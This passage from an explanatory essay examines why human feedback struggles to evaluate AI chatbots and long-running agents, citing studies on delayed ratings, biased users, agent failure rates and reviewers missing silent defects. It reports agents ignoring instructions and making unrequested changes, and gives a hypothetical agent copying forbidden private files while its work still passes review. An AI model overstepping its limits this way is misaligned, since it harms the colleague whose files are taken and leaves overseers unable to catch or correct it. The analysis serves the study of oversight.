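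These results show little more than that people do revise their ratings. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). The pilot tested five qualities, and if those tests were independent, there would be about a 20 per cent chance of at least one result this significant by luck. Homework accounted for 69 per cent of the captured conversations and relationships for very few, so the pilot included little of the kind of advice that Cheng's group studied. All 15 changes in harmfulness ratings were towards greater harm, but the extension collected ratings only from the user, who may never learn how the advice affected someone else.

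The extension can also miss outcomes. It divides the number of different words that the email and the conversation share by the number that appear in either, and prompts the user again only if this ratio exceeds 0.5. An email with 50 different words cannot score more than 0.25 against a conversation with 200, even if every word in the email matches, so a short booking confirmation could never trigger a question about a long conversation. If advice leads someone not to do something, such as apologise, there may be no email to compare.

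Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on the second ratings, so the proposal has been tested only as a way to collect feedback, on a small scale, and not as a way to improve a chatbot. They also leave open which of the two ratings is better. A later rating can include new facts, but it can also be skewed by outcome bias if good advice turned out badly.

A company could avoid asking people anything and instead watch whether they return to the chatbot, but this has its own problem. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove for a simple model of repeated choice that a user's actions alone may not reveal whether she misjudges results. Suppose an option succeeds with probability $\mu$, and the user recognises a success with probability $u$ but mistakes a failure for a success with probability $v$. She then sees successes at the rate

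$$\nu=u\mu+v(1-\mu).$$

If a chatbot's advice works half the time, and a user notices every success but mistakes 40 per cent of failures for successes, she will perceive a success rate of 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. She will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose chatbot gives good advice 70 per cent of the time. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two users.

The proof covers errors that do not depend on what the user believes. For confirmation bias, where people discount results that contradict their expectations, Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect the bias by deliberately making an option fail several times. A biased user keeps choosing the option after an unbiased one would have given up on it. The result is useful in theory, but few companies could justify giving users bad advice to test for bias.

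### Agents that work for hours

An agent can take many actions in response to a single request, such as searching files, writing programs and running them, so a person judging its work may have much more to review than a single chatbot answer. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put this at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be much higher.

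The 16 hours are how long the work would take a person, and the agent may finish much sooner. An evaluator could still receive two days' worth of work from one request, with about an even chance that it has failed. Christiano's evaluators judged clips of one or two seconds.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and others of 86 deployed systems, in which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74 per cent were evaluated mainly by people. If developers let agents run for longer but still rely on people to evaluate them in the same way, each judgement will have to cover more behaviour.

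Deployed agents often depart from what people ask of them. *Wink* (2026) applied an automatic detector to about 42,800 runs of a coding agent over five weeks.

| Problem | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 15.95% |
| Made changes that nobody had requested | 6.62% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.21% |
| Failed when using a tool | 14.02% |
| At least one of these | 29.2% |

The figures for failing to follow instructions do not distinguish agents that took a step the user had forbidden from agents that merely forgot part of the request. They also count everything the detector flagged, including its mistakes. But a reviewer who looks only at whether the task succeeded is most likely to approve a run she would have objected to, had she watched it, when the run falls into one of the first two categories.

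### How well people review an agent's work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people as they supervised a coding agent. The agent's program was correct in some tasks, failed visibly in others, and in the rest had a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they felt very confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

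In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, several said they checked less after a run of good results. One described examining a system's work at first, then letting it carry on once it seemed to be doing well. This saves time when an agent is reliable, but it also means that a long record of approval is partly a result of people checking less. Training a reward model on these approvals would give the same weight to those based on a careful check and those based on a quick glance.

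People can still miss an agent's errors when they are shown more of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who saw a detailed list of the agent's steps with summaries missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A system that gave more weight to confident ratings would therefore give more weight to feedback from this display, even though that feedback was not meaningfully more accurate.

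*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people should supervise agents while they work, because reviewing only the output does not reliably catch errors. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), however, rarely watched their agents in real time and mostly reviewed the results afterwards. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. This worked reasonably well for small tasks, but on longer, more complex ones, their quick scans missed subtle errors.

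These studies mainly concern whether the agent's work was correct. Whether its actions were acceptable may be harder to review, because running a program can expose its faults, but a forbidden step can still lead to a good result. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to repair a program, and in one step it copies a colleague's private files that it had been told not to open. The repaired program passes every test. A reviewer who inspects ten steps at random has a 5 per cent chance of seeing the copy. If she misses it and gives a thumbs-up, she rewards that step along with the other 199.
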